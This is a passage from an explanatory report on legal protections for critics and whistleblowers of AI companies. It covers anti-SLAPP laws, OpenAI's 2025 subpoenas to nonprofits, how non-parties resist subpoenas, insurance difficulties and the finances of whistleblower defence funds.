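X's foreign affiliates also sued Media Matters in Ireland and elsewhere. At Media Matters' request, a federal judge in California blocked the foreign suits because X's earlier terms of service called for disputes to be heard in San Francisco. The Ninth Circuit reversed that order in December 2025, holding that Media Matters had given up any right to rely on the terms by fighting the Irish case for more than a year without mentioning them (MLex's *X Corp. gets US injunction barring foreign suits against Media Matters reversed* (2025)). A critic should therefore check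 the terms of service as soon as a company sues her, and object immediately if they don't allow the suit in that court.

### The uniform act and the count of states

The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for American states, wrote the Uniform Public Expression Protection Act to make protection more consistent across states. Under the model text, a defendant has 60 days to file her motion to dismiss, which pauses the rest of the case. The judge should hold a hearing within 60 days of the motion and rule within 60 days of the hearing. The defendant recovers her fees if the motion succeeds and can appeal immediately if it fails.

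Missouri passed its version in July 2026, which brought the number of states with the uniform act to 17, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (RCFP). The others are Delaware, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan, Minnesota, Montana, New Jersey, Ohio, Oregon, Pennsylvania, South Dakota, Utah and Washington. The count includes Oregon, although its law is only "substantially similar" to the model act, according to Preti Flaherty's *Maine Becomes Seventh State to Enact Uniform Public Expression Protection Act (UPEPA)* (2024).

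California, New York and Texas have their own laws. South Dakota's act brought the number of states with any anti-SLAPP law to 40, according to News/Media Alliance's *Missouri Strengthens Anti-SLAPP Protections, Adopts UPEPA Model*. Some of these laws are weak. Virginia's lets a judge award fees but has no special procedure for ending a case early, so a defendant might have to pay for discovery first.

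Delaware's version covers speech "on a matter of public concern" in lawsuits filed from 15 September 2025 (RCFP's *Delaware*). Most large AI developers are Delaware corporations, but the law helps a critic only if the company sues her there. A Delaware court would usually have no power over someone who has never lived, worked or served on a board in the state.

### Claims that survive the motion

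#### Promises not to speak

An anti-SLAPP motion does little to protect someone who has broken a valid promise not to criticise a company. In *Navellier v. Sletten* (2002), the California Supreme Court accepted that a contract claim can arise from protected speech, but said that people who validly agree not to speak give up the statute's protection if they break that agreement. A former employee who signed a non-disparagement agreement would therefore have to challenge the agreement itself, for example by showing that California law prohibits it.

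Some contract disputes involve speech only incidentally. A screenwriter sued a production company for using his script without paying him. The company argued that the claim arose from making a film, which is protected, but the Ninth Circuit held that it arose from the failure to pay. An AI company that sued a former researcher to recover a signing bonus could likewise argue that its claim arose from her failure to repay, even if it sued because she had criticised it.

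#### Trade secrets

A researcher who gives a newspaper internal test results might persuade a California judge that the company's claim against her arises from speech on a public issue. But if the company can show that the documents contained trade secrets and that she took them without permission, its claim probably has the minimal merit needed to survive. The company can also avoid section 425.16 by suing under the federal trade-secrets statute in federal court, where the section doesn't apply to federal claims.

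In 2019, Texas legislators amended the state's anti-SLAPP law to exempt trade-secret claims that arise from an employment or contractor relationship. An AI company could therefore bring such a claim in state court against an Austin employee over leaked documents, with little risk of an anti-SLAPP motion.

#### Arbitration and illegal speech

In *Sheppard v. Lightpost Museum Fund* (2006), a California appeals court held that a special motion to strike applies to lawsuits in court but not to claims in arbitration. Meta's case against Sarah Wynn-Williams over her memoir began in arbitration, so section 425.16 gave her no quick way to end it. Terms of service can also contain arbitration clauses, so outside researchers may want to check for one before they open an account. The motion also generally doesn't help someone who receives a subpoena, because a subpoena is not a claim.

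The statute doesn't protect speech that is plainly illegal. In *Flatley v. Mauro*, a California Supreme Court case, the dancer Michael Flatley sued a lawyer who had demanded a seven-figure payment to settle a client's allegations against him. The lawyer's anti-SLAPP motion failed because the demand was criminal extortion. A dissenter who offered to keep quiet about a dangerous model in return for money could also lose her protection. If she and the company disagree about whether she broke the law, as X and CCDH did, she can still bring an anti-SLAPP motion.

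### When the company files the motion

Companies also have free speech rights, and many have used section 425.16 as defendants. By 2003 California's legislature had found "a disturbing abuse" of the statute and passed two main exemptions in *California § 425.17*. Defendants can no longer use the motion against certain lawsuits brought solely in the public interest, or against claims over factual statements a business makes about its own or a competitor's products to win customers. If a customer sued an AI company for advertising a model as safe, the company would therefore probably have to defend the case in the ordinary way.

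Employers can still use the motion against their staff. In *Wilson v. Cable News Network* (2019), a journalist sued CNN for discrimination and retaliation after it dismissed him over alleged plagiarism. The California Supreme Court held that such claims aren't automatically exempt from the motion, but that most of CNN's decisions about his job, such as denying him promotions, didn't count as protected speech. An AI company would find it harder than a news organisation to argue that dismissing a researcher was an exercise of free speech.

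Anti-SLAPP laws can also protect a company when a researcher who criticised it sues over what it said about them. OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in January 2026 and accused her of discrimination, which she denies. If she sued for defamation in California, OpenAI could file an anti-SLAPP motion arguing that it had made a public statement on a matter of public interest. Discovery would stop, and she would have to produce evidence that the accusation was false. If she failed, she would owe OpenAI's legal fees.

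### Can early dismissal defeat a valid claim?

Her case would also illustrate the main objection to anti-SLAPP laws, which is that a plaintiff has to show evidence before she can demand any from the other side. Some of the best evidence about why OpenAI dismissed her would be in its own files. The problem is worse for public figures. They must prove that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility, which usually requires access to the defendant's private messages.

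In 2015 Washington's Supreme Court struck down the state's first anti-SLAPP law, passed in 2010, because it violated the right to a jury trial by having judges decide disputed facts in cases that were not frivolous. Lawmakers replaced it in 2021 with the first version of the uniform act. RCFP explains that the new law uses the existing standards for dismissal and summary judgment, so judges apply those tests earlier in the case instead of a stricter one.

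California's anti-SLAPP law requires plaintiffs to show only minimal merit, forbids judges from weighing the evidence, and lets them order limited discovery for good cause. These safeguards work well for an AI company suing a critic, because the company already has its own contracts, server logs and sales figures, and knows whether the critic's claims about its model are true. They give much less protection to an individual suing a company, who has to persuade a judge to allow discovery before she knows what it would reveal. Judges could reduce this problem by allowing discovery more readily when the defendant holds nearly all the evidence.

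### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU adopted its anti-SLAPP law, Directive 2024/1069, in April 2024, and gave member states until 7 May 2026 to write it into national law. It covers cross-border civil cases about public participation. If OpenAI's Irish subsidiary sued a Dutch campaigner in Amsterdam, the directive would apply because the two sides are based in different countries. It would not apply if a French AI company sued a French critic in Paris over a wholly French matter, unless France had extended the rules to domestic cases. Like California's motion, the directive doesn't cover arbitration.

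A court must be able to dismiss a claim early if it is "manifestly unfounded", and once the defendant asks for this, the company has to substantiate its claim. This standard is harder for the defendant to meet than California's, so an arguable claim with no evidence behind it might survive longer in Europe. But most European courts don't have American-style discovery, so a delay costs less.

The court can also order the company to provide security for costs, which is money set aside early in the case to cover the defendant's expenses if she wins. This guards against a plaintiff who might disappear or go bankrupt. A large AI company can pay those expenses anyway, but its critic can't use the security to fund her defence while the case continues.

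If the court finds the case abusive, it can order the company to pay the defendant's full legal costs unless they are excessive. This improves on the usual rule in countries such as Germany, where the loser pays an amount set by a fixed scale, which may be well below the actual bill.

The directive also offers Europeans some help against American lawsuits. Courts in the EU must refuse to enforce a judgment from outside the bloc if they would consider the case manifestly unfounded or abusive under their own law. A critic who lives in the EU can ask her local courts to make a foreign company compensate her for the cost of defending such a case abroad. She would still need to pay American lawyers first, or ignore the lawsuit and risk losing any assets in the United States.

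Protection in the United Kingdom is much narrower. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 provides for early dismissal in England and Wales, but only when the lawsuit concerns information about economic crime, such as fraud or money laundering. To avoid dismissal, the company suing would have to show that it was more likely than not to win at trial, a stricter test than California's. A critic who accused an AI company of deceiving its investors about safety tests might qualify, but one who warned that a model could help someone build a weapon would not.

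A broader bill lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election. Critics whom the 2023 Act doesn't cover have to rely on ordinary defamation law, which requires a company to show serious financial loss and gives a defence to people who reasonably believed that publication was in the public interest. These protections can defeat a claim, but often only after a trial. In England the loser normally pays the winner's legal costs, so a critic who keeps fighting also risks having to pay the company's.

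## Subpoenas to outside critics and the loss of insurance

In 2025, while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised its plan to restructure. It suspected that Musk or other competitors were funding them. The nonprofits were not parties to the lawsuit, so there was no claim against them to defeat, but each had to decide quickly what to hand over.

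*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) lists the subpoena recipients. The Midas Project, a watchdog that studies AI companies, had an income below $75,000 the previous year, and its founder, Tyler Johnston, was its only employee. Encode, a policy group with three full-time staff, had worked on SB 53, California's AI safety law. The others were the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against large-scale risks from AI; Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST); the consumer group Ekō; the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI); and the San Francisco Foundation.

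### What OpenAI asked for

On the evening of 19 August, Johnston's roommate in Oklahoma texted him that a man was at the door with legal documents. Johnston was in California, so he received them by email. They were two 15-page subpoenas, one for The Midas Project and one for him personally. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, also received two subpoenas that month, which a sheriff's deputy brought to his home during dinner. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, received a personal subpoena in August, and the institute received its own on 2 October.

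OpenAI later published its nine requests to Encode, which Mowshowitz transcribes in *OpenAI #15*. Six concerned Musk, other named outsiders or attempts to buy OpenAI, and the other three went well beyond those subjects.

| Request | What OpenAI wanted from Encode | Limited to Musk or other named outsiders? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4 and 8 | Musk's part in founding Encode, any donations from him, and his role in an open letter to OpenAI | Yes |
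| 2 and 3 | Messages and coordination with Musk, Meta, Mark Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute over OpenAI or the lawsuit | Yes |
| 9 | Documents about Musk's February 2025 bid for OpenAI, or anyone else's | No, but limited to bids |
| 5 | Every funder, with the amount and date of each gift | No |
| 6 | Everything about OpenAI's governance or structure, and possible changes to it | No |
| 7 | Everything about SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI | No |

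The subpoena to The Midas Project also sought the identities of all its funders and everything it had on OpenAI's governance. According to Field, the subpoena to LASST covered two other California bills, one of which might have blocked OpenAI's restructuring.

These requests also put other people at risk. The Midas Project had helped produce *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report that drew on confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees. Johnston says OpenAI was in effect asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the restructuring. A former employee on that list might have broken a confidentiality agreement by talking to the group.

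### What the recipients and the judges did

Calvin told Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, that Encode had formally replied that it would produce no documents because Musk did not fund it, and that OpenAI never answered. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave a compatible account, saying that Encode's lawyers denied having some of the material and refused to provide the rest. Johnston found a lawyer, learned that he did not have to produce everything, and by October had avoided handing over the full set of documents.

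OpenAI apparently never asked a judge to enforce these subpoenas, so no court ruled on the nonprofits' objections. The rulings that critics cite concerned a wider dispute over evidence about Musk's $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI. Musk's lawyers called OpenAI's requests expansive and irrelevant to that stage of the case. OpenAI replied that the requests were targeted and would "span weeks, not years", according to NDTV.

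In August, a judge who had earlier allowed OpenAI to pursue the subject wrote that the court was reconsidering after seeing "the scope of the discovery and potential discovery" that OpenAI was attempting. On 29 August a magistrate judge, who handles matters such as evidence disputes for the trial judge, blocked further discovery on the bid and on any involvement by Meta. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that the judge said this discovery must wait. OpenAI might still be able to ask again later, and the ruling did not decide whether it could ask a nonprofit about its funders.

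### OpenAI's explanation

Kwon defended the subpoenas in two public statements in October 2025. He said Encode had inserted itself into the lawsuit by filing an amicus brief, a document in which an outsider offers arguments to the court. The brief supported some of Musk's arguments against the restructuring. Kwon thought it odd for a safety group to side with Musk, and said OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a commercial interest in harming the company. He said other groups had also campaigned against the restructuring after Musk sued, and that some of them were new.

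He also answered complaints about the breadth of the requests. Asking for "all" documents on a subject is standard wording, he said, and the two sides' lawyers then negotiate over what the recipient will actually produce. OpenAI's law firm had used its usual vendor to deliver Calvin's subpoena, deputies often do such work part-time, and OpenAI had been told that someone phoned Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. Kwon denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying that it had only suggested ways to harmonise the bill with other standards. (It had asked California's governor to treat companies as compliant if they had signed certain federal or international agreements. Calvin argues that this could have exempted OpenAI from important parts of the law.)

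OpenAI had a legal reason to ask about Musk. In April 2025, it filed counterclaims accusing him of a damaging campaign against the company, including a fake takeover bid. On 12 August, a week before the visit to Johnston's home, Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims (Reuters, *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court*, 2025). If Musk had secretly paid nonprofits to attack OpenAI, the payments would have been good evidence for those claims.

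### Routine discovery or intimidation?

Parts of the episode look routine. Serving subpoenas in person is common, and Musk's side went to greater lengths to reach Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Its process servers and investigators tried 11 times to hand her a subpoena before a judge let them send it by FedEx (Eslinger, 2025, *Musk Accuses OpenAI Ex-Exec Of Subpoena 'Cat And Mouse'*). The litigator Ray Seilie notes that OpenAI asked Calvin only for documents, though it could have demanded a full day of sworn testimony. He takes this as a sign that OpenAI was sincerely looking for a link to Musk (Belanger, 2025, *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*).

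Some of OpenAI's suspicions were more reasonable than others. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, so a question about its current funding was fair. Johnston rejected Kwon's description of The Midas Project as "suddenly newly formed", saying it was 19 months old. But that means it was founded within weeks of Musk's first lawsuit in early 2024, so Kwon was roughly right about the timing, although the timing is very weak evidence of a connection.

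The evidence against CANI was weaker still. Its chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The elderly couple behind the company said they had named it after the street, which used to be Tesla Street, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. Before it was subpoenaed, Ekō had told OpenAI that small donors provided over 70% of its money and that it had campaigned against Musk. The San Francisco Foundation says it had also told OpenAI that it had no relationship with him.

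Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI and later opposed its restructuring, accepts that the counterclaims entitled OpenAI to ask outsiders about Musk if it had good grounds and kept the requests narrow. But he notes that Encode had already disclosed its funding in its brief, and that Ekō, LASST and The Midas Project had not filed briefs. All four groups had campaigned against the restructuring.

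In its request about SB 53, OpenAI asked for "all Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI", and mentioned coordination with Musk only as one example. It sent the request while legislators were still debating the bill. Kwon's point about negotiation doesn't justify this. Lawyers do often start with broad requests and narrow them later, but the recipient needs a lawyer to negotiate the narrower version.

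The requests about Musk look like ordinary discovery, but the ones about all funders, OpenAI's governance and SB 53 look badly excessive. The documents don't prove why OpenAI included these broader requests. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen is certain the purpose was intimidation. The journalist Timothy Lee suggests that OpenAI may have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them, which he doesn't consider much better. That could plausibly explain the original drafting, but Kwon defended the requests after seeing the complaints. OpenAI's failure to enforce them doesn't settle the question, because a company would probably have gone to court whether it badly needed the evidence or was determined to harass its critics.

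Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the subpoenas, saying he did so "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career". In April 2026, Kwon asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate Musk himself for "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).

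### How a non-party can resist

An anti-SLAPP motion doesn't work against a subpoena, so a non-party has to rely mainly on discovery rules and the First Amendment to challenge one.

#### Undue burden and Rule 45

Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which governs subpoenas in federal cases, requires the sender to "take reasonable steps to avoid imposing undue burden". The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware noted this requirement in a dispute over subpoenas to Musk's advisers. Evidence must also be relevant and proportionate to the needs of the case, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas restates in its *Order* (2026) in another lawsuit between Musk's companies and OpenAI.

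The cheapest defence is a written objection. The recipient must send it within 14 days of receiving the subpoena, or by the date the documents are due if that comes first. She can then withhold the disputed documents unless the sender obtains a court order. If she misses the deadline, she usually loses the right to object, and if she ignores the subpoena, a court can hold her in contempt.

She can also ask a judge to cancel (quash) or narrow the subpoena. *Benjamin Mann motion to quash deposition subpoena* (2025) shows the usual arguments. Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic who had worked at OpenAI, objected to being questioned by people suing OpenAI. His lawyers argued that he had no unique information, that the plaintiffs hadn't first tried to get it from OpenAI, and that his personal responsibilities made the burden excessive. Encode could have made a similar argument, since OpenAI has its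 own records on its governance and could ask Musk, a party to the case, whom he had paid.

Rule 45 can also make the party that sent a subpoena pay the cost of complying with it. If a non-party objects and a judge orders her to comply anyway, the order must protect her from significant expense. In *Legal Voice v. Stormans* (2013), a women's rights group had spent about $20,000 complying with a subpoena in a case over emergency contraception. The Ninth Circuit held that this expense was significant and that the judge had to shift the cost. It also held that judges don't have to penalise a party every time a subpoena is too broad.

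Suppose a small watchdog's lawyer charges $400 an hour. (These figures are invented.) Reading the subpoena, checking the files and writing an objection takes 15 hours and costs $6,000. If the company goes to court, arguing the point takes another 60 hours and costs $24,000. Full compliance means reviewing 12,000 messages at 60 an hour, which costs:

$$\frac{12{,}000}{60} \times \$400 = \$80{,}000$$

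That is more than The Midas Project's annual income. Under *Legal Voice*, the company might have to pay much of that sum if the watchdog objects and loses. But courts often don't count the $30,000 spent resisting as a cost of compliance. The watchdog could therefore recover more if it loses and hands over its files than if it protects them.

#### The right to associate in private

The First Amendment protects people's freedom to join together for political purposes, and forced disclosure can discourage them from doing so. In 1958 the Supreme Court used this principle to stop Alabama from obtaining the membership lists of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. The Ninth Circuit applied it to discovery between private opponents in *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010). It refused to let couples challenging California's ban on same-sex marriage obtain internal campaign messages from the ban's official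 sponsors.

A group that relies on *Perry* must first show that disclosure would probably lead to harassment, drive away members or otherwise chill its political activity. Sworn statements from staff or donors can be enough. The other side must then show that the information is highly relevant, a stricter test than ordinary relevance. Its request must also be carefully tailored, and it must have no other good source for the information.

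OpenAI would have struggled to meet that test for Encode's full donor list or its internal discussions of SB 53. Encode's messages to outsiders, such as its emails to legislators, might not qualify for protection, because the court shielded campaign messages only among the core people who planned strategy. A watchdog might be able to keep its sources confidential by claiming the protection that federal courts in California give journalists, which the Ninth Circuit has extended to people who write investigative books.

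#### Why a letter still takes a lawyer

An individual may represent herself in federal court, but an organisation generally can't appear without a lawyer. Johnston could have argued his own case but not The Midas Project's, even though he was its only employee. Even a simple objection requires legal judgement, because the recipient has to object to specific requests and describe what she is withholding without revealing the confidential parts. She also has to preserve the requested documents, even if she objects to producing them.

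The court's location adds to the work of contesting a subpoena. A non-party normally files her challenge in the federal court near where she has to comply, which for Johnston could have been in Oklahoma. *Perry* doesn't bind judges there, because their appeals court uses its own balancing test for associational privacy.

Encode's lawyers worked for free. Calvin told Field that this saved Encode thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, said OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees.

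### The Midas Project's search for insurance

After receiving the subpoenas, Johnston tried to buy insurance against future legal costs. He says every insurer he approached refused, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk as the reason. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he told Field.

This account comes from Johnston alone. Landymore repeats it in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands*, as does Belanger, but both rely on him, and no insurer has confirmed it publicly. Other insurers may have refused because The Midas Project was new, tiny and critical of rich companies. Still, his account is believable because of how this kind of insurance works.

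#### What media liability insurance covers

Watchdogs and small publishers usually protect themselves with media liability insurance. It pays for lawyers, settlements and judgments when someone sues them over what they publish, usually for defamation, invasion of privacy or copyright infringement. Some policies also pay for a lawyer to respond to a subpoena for unpublished material, which would have helped Johnston in August 2025. Policies usually exclude deliberate lies, and many don't cover breach of contract, such as breaking a website's terms of service.

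A small organisation might pay roughly $1,000 to $5,000 a year for $1 million of cover, plus the first few thousand dollars of each claim. Premiums tend to be higher for groups that investigate named companies. A $2,500 premium would take at least 3% of The Midas Project's income, which is affordable but noticeable.

#### Why a known dispute puts insurers off

An applicant who hides a known dispute from the insurer can later lose the cover, as with directors' insurance, so Johnston couldn't safely withhold the subpoenas. If he disclosed them, the insurer had to consider whether OpenAI would sue next.

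Suppose that a lawsuit would cost the insurer $200,000 to defend. Ignoring its other expenses, a premium of $2,500 covers the risk only if the annual chance of a lawsuit is 1.25% or less. If a public dispute raises that chance to 10%, the insurer needs:

$$0.10 \times \$200{,}000 = \$20{,}000 \text{ a year}$$

That is more than a quarter of The Midas Project's income. The insurer could offer a cheaper policy that excludes disputes with OpenAI, but a group known for *The OpenAI Files* would then lose much of the protection it needs. Refusing such a small customer is less trouble than working out a special price, so an insurer could refuse without believing that Johnston had done anything wrong.

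The subpoena's effect on insurance could therefore last much longer than the subpoena. If a company sues over its next critical report, The Midas Project will have to find the money for its defence elsewhere. AI developers also have trouble finding enough insurance, but Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits. A watchdog without investors should buy insurance that covers subpoenas before it publishes anything likely to anger a large company.

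### Possible reforms

The simplest change would be to make a company start with a narrow question. OpenAI could have asked each nonprofit for a short sworn statement on whether Musk or a competitor had funded or directed its work on the restructuring. Johnston says he would happily have answered. A judge could then allow broader requests if a nonprofit said yes, or if OpenAI had evidence that its denial was false. Companies could still use subpoenas for the legitimate purpose of finding out whether a rival was secretly paying nonprofits to attack them.

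Judges could go further and require permission before anyone subpoenas an advocacy group for its donors or lobbying plans in someone else's lawsuit. That would delay some legitimate requests and add to busy courts' work. But a judge would see the request about SB 53 before a nonprofit had to pay a lawyer to object to it.

Rule 45 could also require the sender to pay the recipient's reasonable fees for objecting if the sender dropped a request or a judge narrowed it substantially. In the example above, those fees would be $6,000 for the letter or $30,000 after a court fight. Having to pay either sum would not deter OpenAI from asking for evidence it really needed, but recovering it would matter a great deal to a group with an income of $75,000. Lawyers would also be more willing to take such cases without upfront payment.

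Washington, D.C.'s anti-SLAPP law offers a partial model. It allows a special motion to quash demands for information that would identify a person who spoke on a public issue, and a judge can award the winner's costs. Lawmakers could extend this protection to donor lists and internal strategy. Since federal courts follow their own discovery rules, Congress or the judges who draft those rules would have to adopt the protection for it to apply in cases like Musk's.

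Judges could also give privacy more weight when deciding whether a request is proportionate. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Case Amplifies Legal Tension Between Discovery, Privacy* discusses that proposal in the context of another case, in which OpenAI itself called an order to preserve data "unduly burdensome". Such a rule would help a watchdog whose documents are cheap to copy when handing them over would expose its sources.

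None of these changes would require an insurer to cover a group already in a dispute. Regulators could forbid insurers to refuse applicants only because they had received a non-party subpoena, but insurers might then raise prices for every small publisher. Watchdogs could probably do better by buying a group policy before any of them is in a dispute. The insurer would collect a larger premium and spread the risk, and the contract could guarantee that a member who receives a subpoena can renew.

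## Legal defence funds: how they work and what they can afford

A legal defence fund can help people and groups that the other protections don't cover, such as a watchdog that insurers have turned away or a former employee whose old company is suing her. Unlike a court's fee award, it can also pay while the case is running. But it can spend only what donors or members give it, and the funds that serve AI whistleblowers are small.

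### Ways to organise the money

A charity can collect donations in advance and make grants to people who meet its criteria. American donors can usually deduct these gifts from their taxable income. In return, the charity must serve a large or open-ended class of people, such as workers who report dangers from AI. It can't be set up to pay one named engineer's legal bills, but it can choose her from its applicants. Unlike a director whose contract guarantees advancement, she has no right to the money.

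A trust can fund one person's legal defence. Donors give money to a trustee, who pays the lawyers and follows a written rule for any money left over. The gifts aren't deductible, and an American who gives more than $19,000 in 2026 has to file a gift tax return, although very few will owe any tax. If the trust is irrevocable, donors can't take their money back, even if the dispute becomes embarrassing.

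A crowdfunding appeal is quicker to start. *Litigate-for-Impact* asked for money towards a planned lawsuit against an AI developer. The lawyer had agreed to be paid out of any damages, but the plaintiff would still have to pay the other expenses, win or lose. The organisers promised to return unspent money or give it to a group that supports insiders at AI companies. An appeal needs publicity, so it is a poor option for people who want to stay anonymous. It would also be awkward for someone like Sarah Wynn-Williams, who is under an arbitration order not to criticise Meta.

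Some lawyers work pro bono (for free), as Encode's did when OpenAI subpoenaed it. That can be worth more than a grant. But a law firm generally can't act against a client without consent, and many large firms now have AI developers as clients. The dissenter may still have to pay for expert witnesses and court reporters.

In a membership scheme, organisations pay a yearly fee and the scheme defends any member that gets sued. It works much like insurance, so it can do little for an organisation that joins after its legal trouble has started.

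#### Who the lawyer works for

A lawyer's duty is to the client, whoever pays, under the same professional rules that applied to Ilya Sutskever's lawyers. So a fund that wants a court to set a precedent can't order a dissenter to reject a settlement. But it can decline to pay for the next stage, which may have much the same effect on someone with no other money. At the start, a dissenter should ask for a written budget showing which stages the fund has promised to cover.

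A fund also wants to know how strong a case is before paying for it. If the dissenter shares her lawyer's confidential assessment with the fund, she may lose the right to keep it from the company. AIWI advises people who already have a lawyer to let the lawyer approach the fund.

### The three funds for AI insiders

AIWI lists three organisations that give AI whistleblowers both free legal advice and money. The litigator Tyler Whitmer founded Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a small American legal nonprofit, in 2024. Psst.org, also founded in 2024, collects tech workers' concerns in an encrypted online "Safe" and connects people who report similar problems. The Signals Network has supported whistleblowers in many industries since 2017.

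| | LASST | Psst.org | The Signals Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Current and former AI employees, contractors and other insiders, plus supporters such as relatives and journalists | Current and former tech industry insiders | Individuals who report wrongdoing in tech, AI, health care, finance, government and some other fields |
| Must they show financial need? | Whistleblowers no, supporters yes | Depends on the case | Depends on the case, including assets and other funding |
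| Legal costs | Lawyers, court fees, experts and responses to subpoenas | Court fees and, to a limited extent, outside lawyers | Lawyers and court fees |
| Other costs | None | Living costs, security and mental health care, among others | Similar, plus temporary relocation, but not long-term living costs |
| Countries | United States | Worldwide | Worldwide |
| Payment before the cost arises | Possible, but LASST prefers to pay afterwards | Possible | Preferred |

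A director could probably apply to LASST, because AIWI's applicant guide, *LASST*, includes people with "any other 'insider' relationship" to a company. According to the guide, LASST can also pay for subpoenas "regardless of source or form", so a former director called as a witness could ask for help with a deposition.

Outside critics such as The Midas Project have fewer options. The group might qualify for LASST's help as a supporter of the former OpenAI employees who spoke to it in confidence, but it would have to show financial need. The Signals Network has no employment requirement, according to AIWI's *The Signals Network Whistleblower Protection Fund (WPF)*, but it helps individuals. It might therefore be more willing to help The Midas Project's founder with his personal subpoena than the organisation with its own.

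The Signals Network can decide on an application in one or two days. Applicants need a lawyer for a formal application but not for the first conversation. AIWI's *Psst.org* says Psst can also fast-track urgent cases.

The effect of LASST's preference for paying afterwards depends on how long the dissenter has to wait. If LASST repaid each bill within a month, the dissenter in the earlier examples would never be out of pocket for more than one or two payments. Her savings would still run out in month 18 if LASST waited until the case ended.

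#### Is LASST's fund still open?

Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund*, last changed on 3 April 2026, marks LASST's fund as inactive without giving a reason. AIWI was still inviting applications in July 2026.

AIWI is the more reliable source because it specialises in directing AI insiders to help, while the Field Guide is a broad directory of civic technology projects. But LASST's undated fundraising profile, *Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST)*, describes its campaigns, court briefs and research without mentioning the fund. The fund most likely still exists but is a minor part of LASST's work. Anyone planning to rely on it may want to ask LASST first whether it is available and how much money it has.

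### What the funds can afford

#### The Signals Network

The Signals Network received 556 requests for help in 2025 and supported 79 people (The Signals Network, *Impact Report 2025*, 2026), up from 151 requests and 40 people in 2024 (The Signals Network, 2025). The number of people it supported nearly doubled, but fell relative to the number of requests, from about 26% to 14%. Only one of the 79 cases became public, that of a former commander in a Californian sheriff's office, so outsiders can't tell how many involved AI.

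Siviq's *The Signals Network Inc*, a copy of its tax filing, shows that it spent $972,546 in the year to June 2025, which was $242,713 more than it took in. Of that, $204,912 went on what the filing calls whistleblower protection. For the following year it budgeted only $105,000 for its protection programme. Divided among 79 people, that comes to about $1,300 each, or a little over three hours of a lawyer's time at $400 an hour. (The calendar and budget years don't match exactly, and staff provide a lot of help that this figure leaves out.)

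The filing doesn't show how much of the protection money went to lawyers. The Signals Network's *How we support whistleblowers* says its fund makes grants for legal, medical and other expenses, but the filing reports no grants to individuals. The fund may pay lawyers and other suppliers directly.

The Signals Network's income is also unsteady. Its *289% increase in 2025!* (2025) reports that fundraising had "never been so hard" and that the organisation had considered cutting the protection programme, the team and the fund before new and existing donors gave more. MacArthur Foundation's *The Signals Network* lists a $600,000 grant over three years from 2026, which should make the next few budgets less precarious.

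#### Psst.org

Psst.org's first tax filing covers 2024, when the organisation had existed for only a few months. Psst.org took in $89,500, spent $53,826 and ended the year with $35,674, according to Siviq's *Psstorg Incorporated*. A funding appeal from around the same time, Manifund's *Re-inventing whistleblowing as collective action*, reports a grant of $400,000 and $16,000 from individuals. The grant is larger than the total income in the filing, so it probably arrived later or went through another organisation.

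The appeal was to improve and advertise the Safe, not to pay legal bills. Jones (2025) reported in *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* that Psst had five employees and a network of lawyers who worked free or for a share of any award. Psst's main contribution is therefore probably advice and introductions.

#### LASST

LASST's best-documented donor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) recommends $278,000 for LASST. It also recommends $29,000 with LASST as the receiving charity, but that money is for a separate group, Legal Safety Lab. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommends another $150,000 for LASST, including a $50,000 matching pledge that LASST can collect only by raising money from other donors.

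Both announcements include a warning that details may change before payment, so they confirm only what the fund intended to give LASST. The recommendations are for general support, which can pay for staff and campaigns as well as whistleblowers' lawyers.

Lucido's *Legal Advocates for Safe Science and* gives LASST's 2024 revenue as $756,000 and its assets as $668,000. It also gives zero expenses, which can't be right because the same page lists $30,000 in executive pay. There appears to be no public figure for the defence fund itself.

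#### How many defences?

The table divides each sum by $200,000, the cost of the two-year defence in the earlier examples.

| Fund | Money available | Full defences |
|---|---|---|
| The Signals Network | Protection budget for July 2025 to June 2026: $105,000 | 0.5 |
| The Signals Network | Reserves without donor restrictions, June 2025: $175,658 | 0.9 |
| Psst.org | All net assets, end of 2024: $35,674 | 0.2 |
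| LASST | All assets, 2024: $668,000 | 3.3 |

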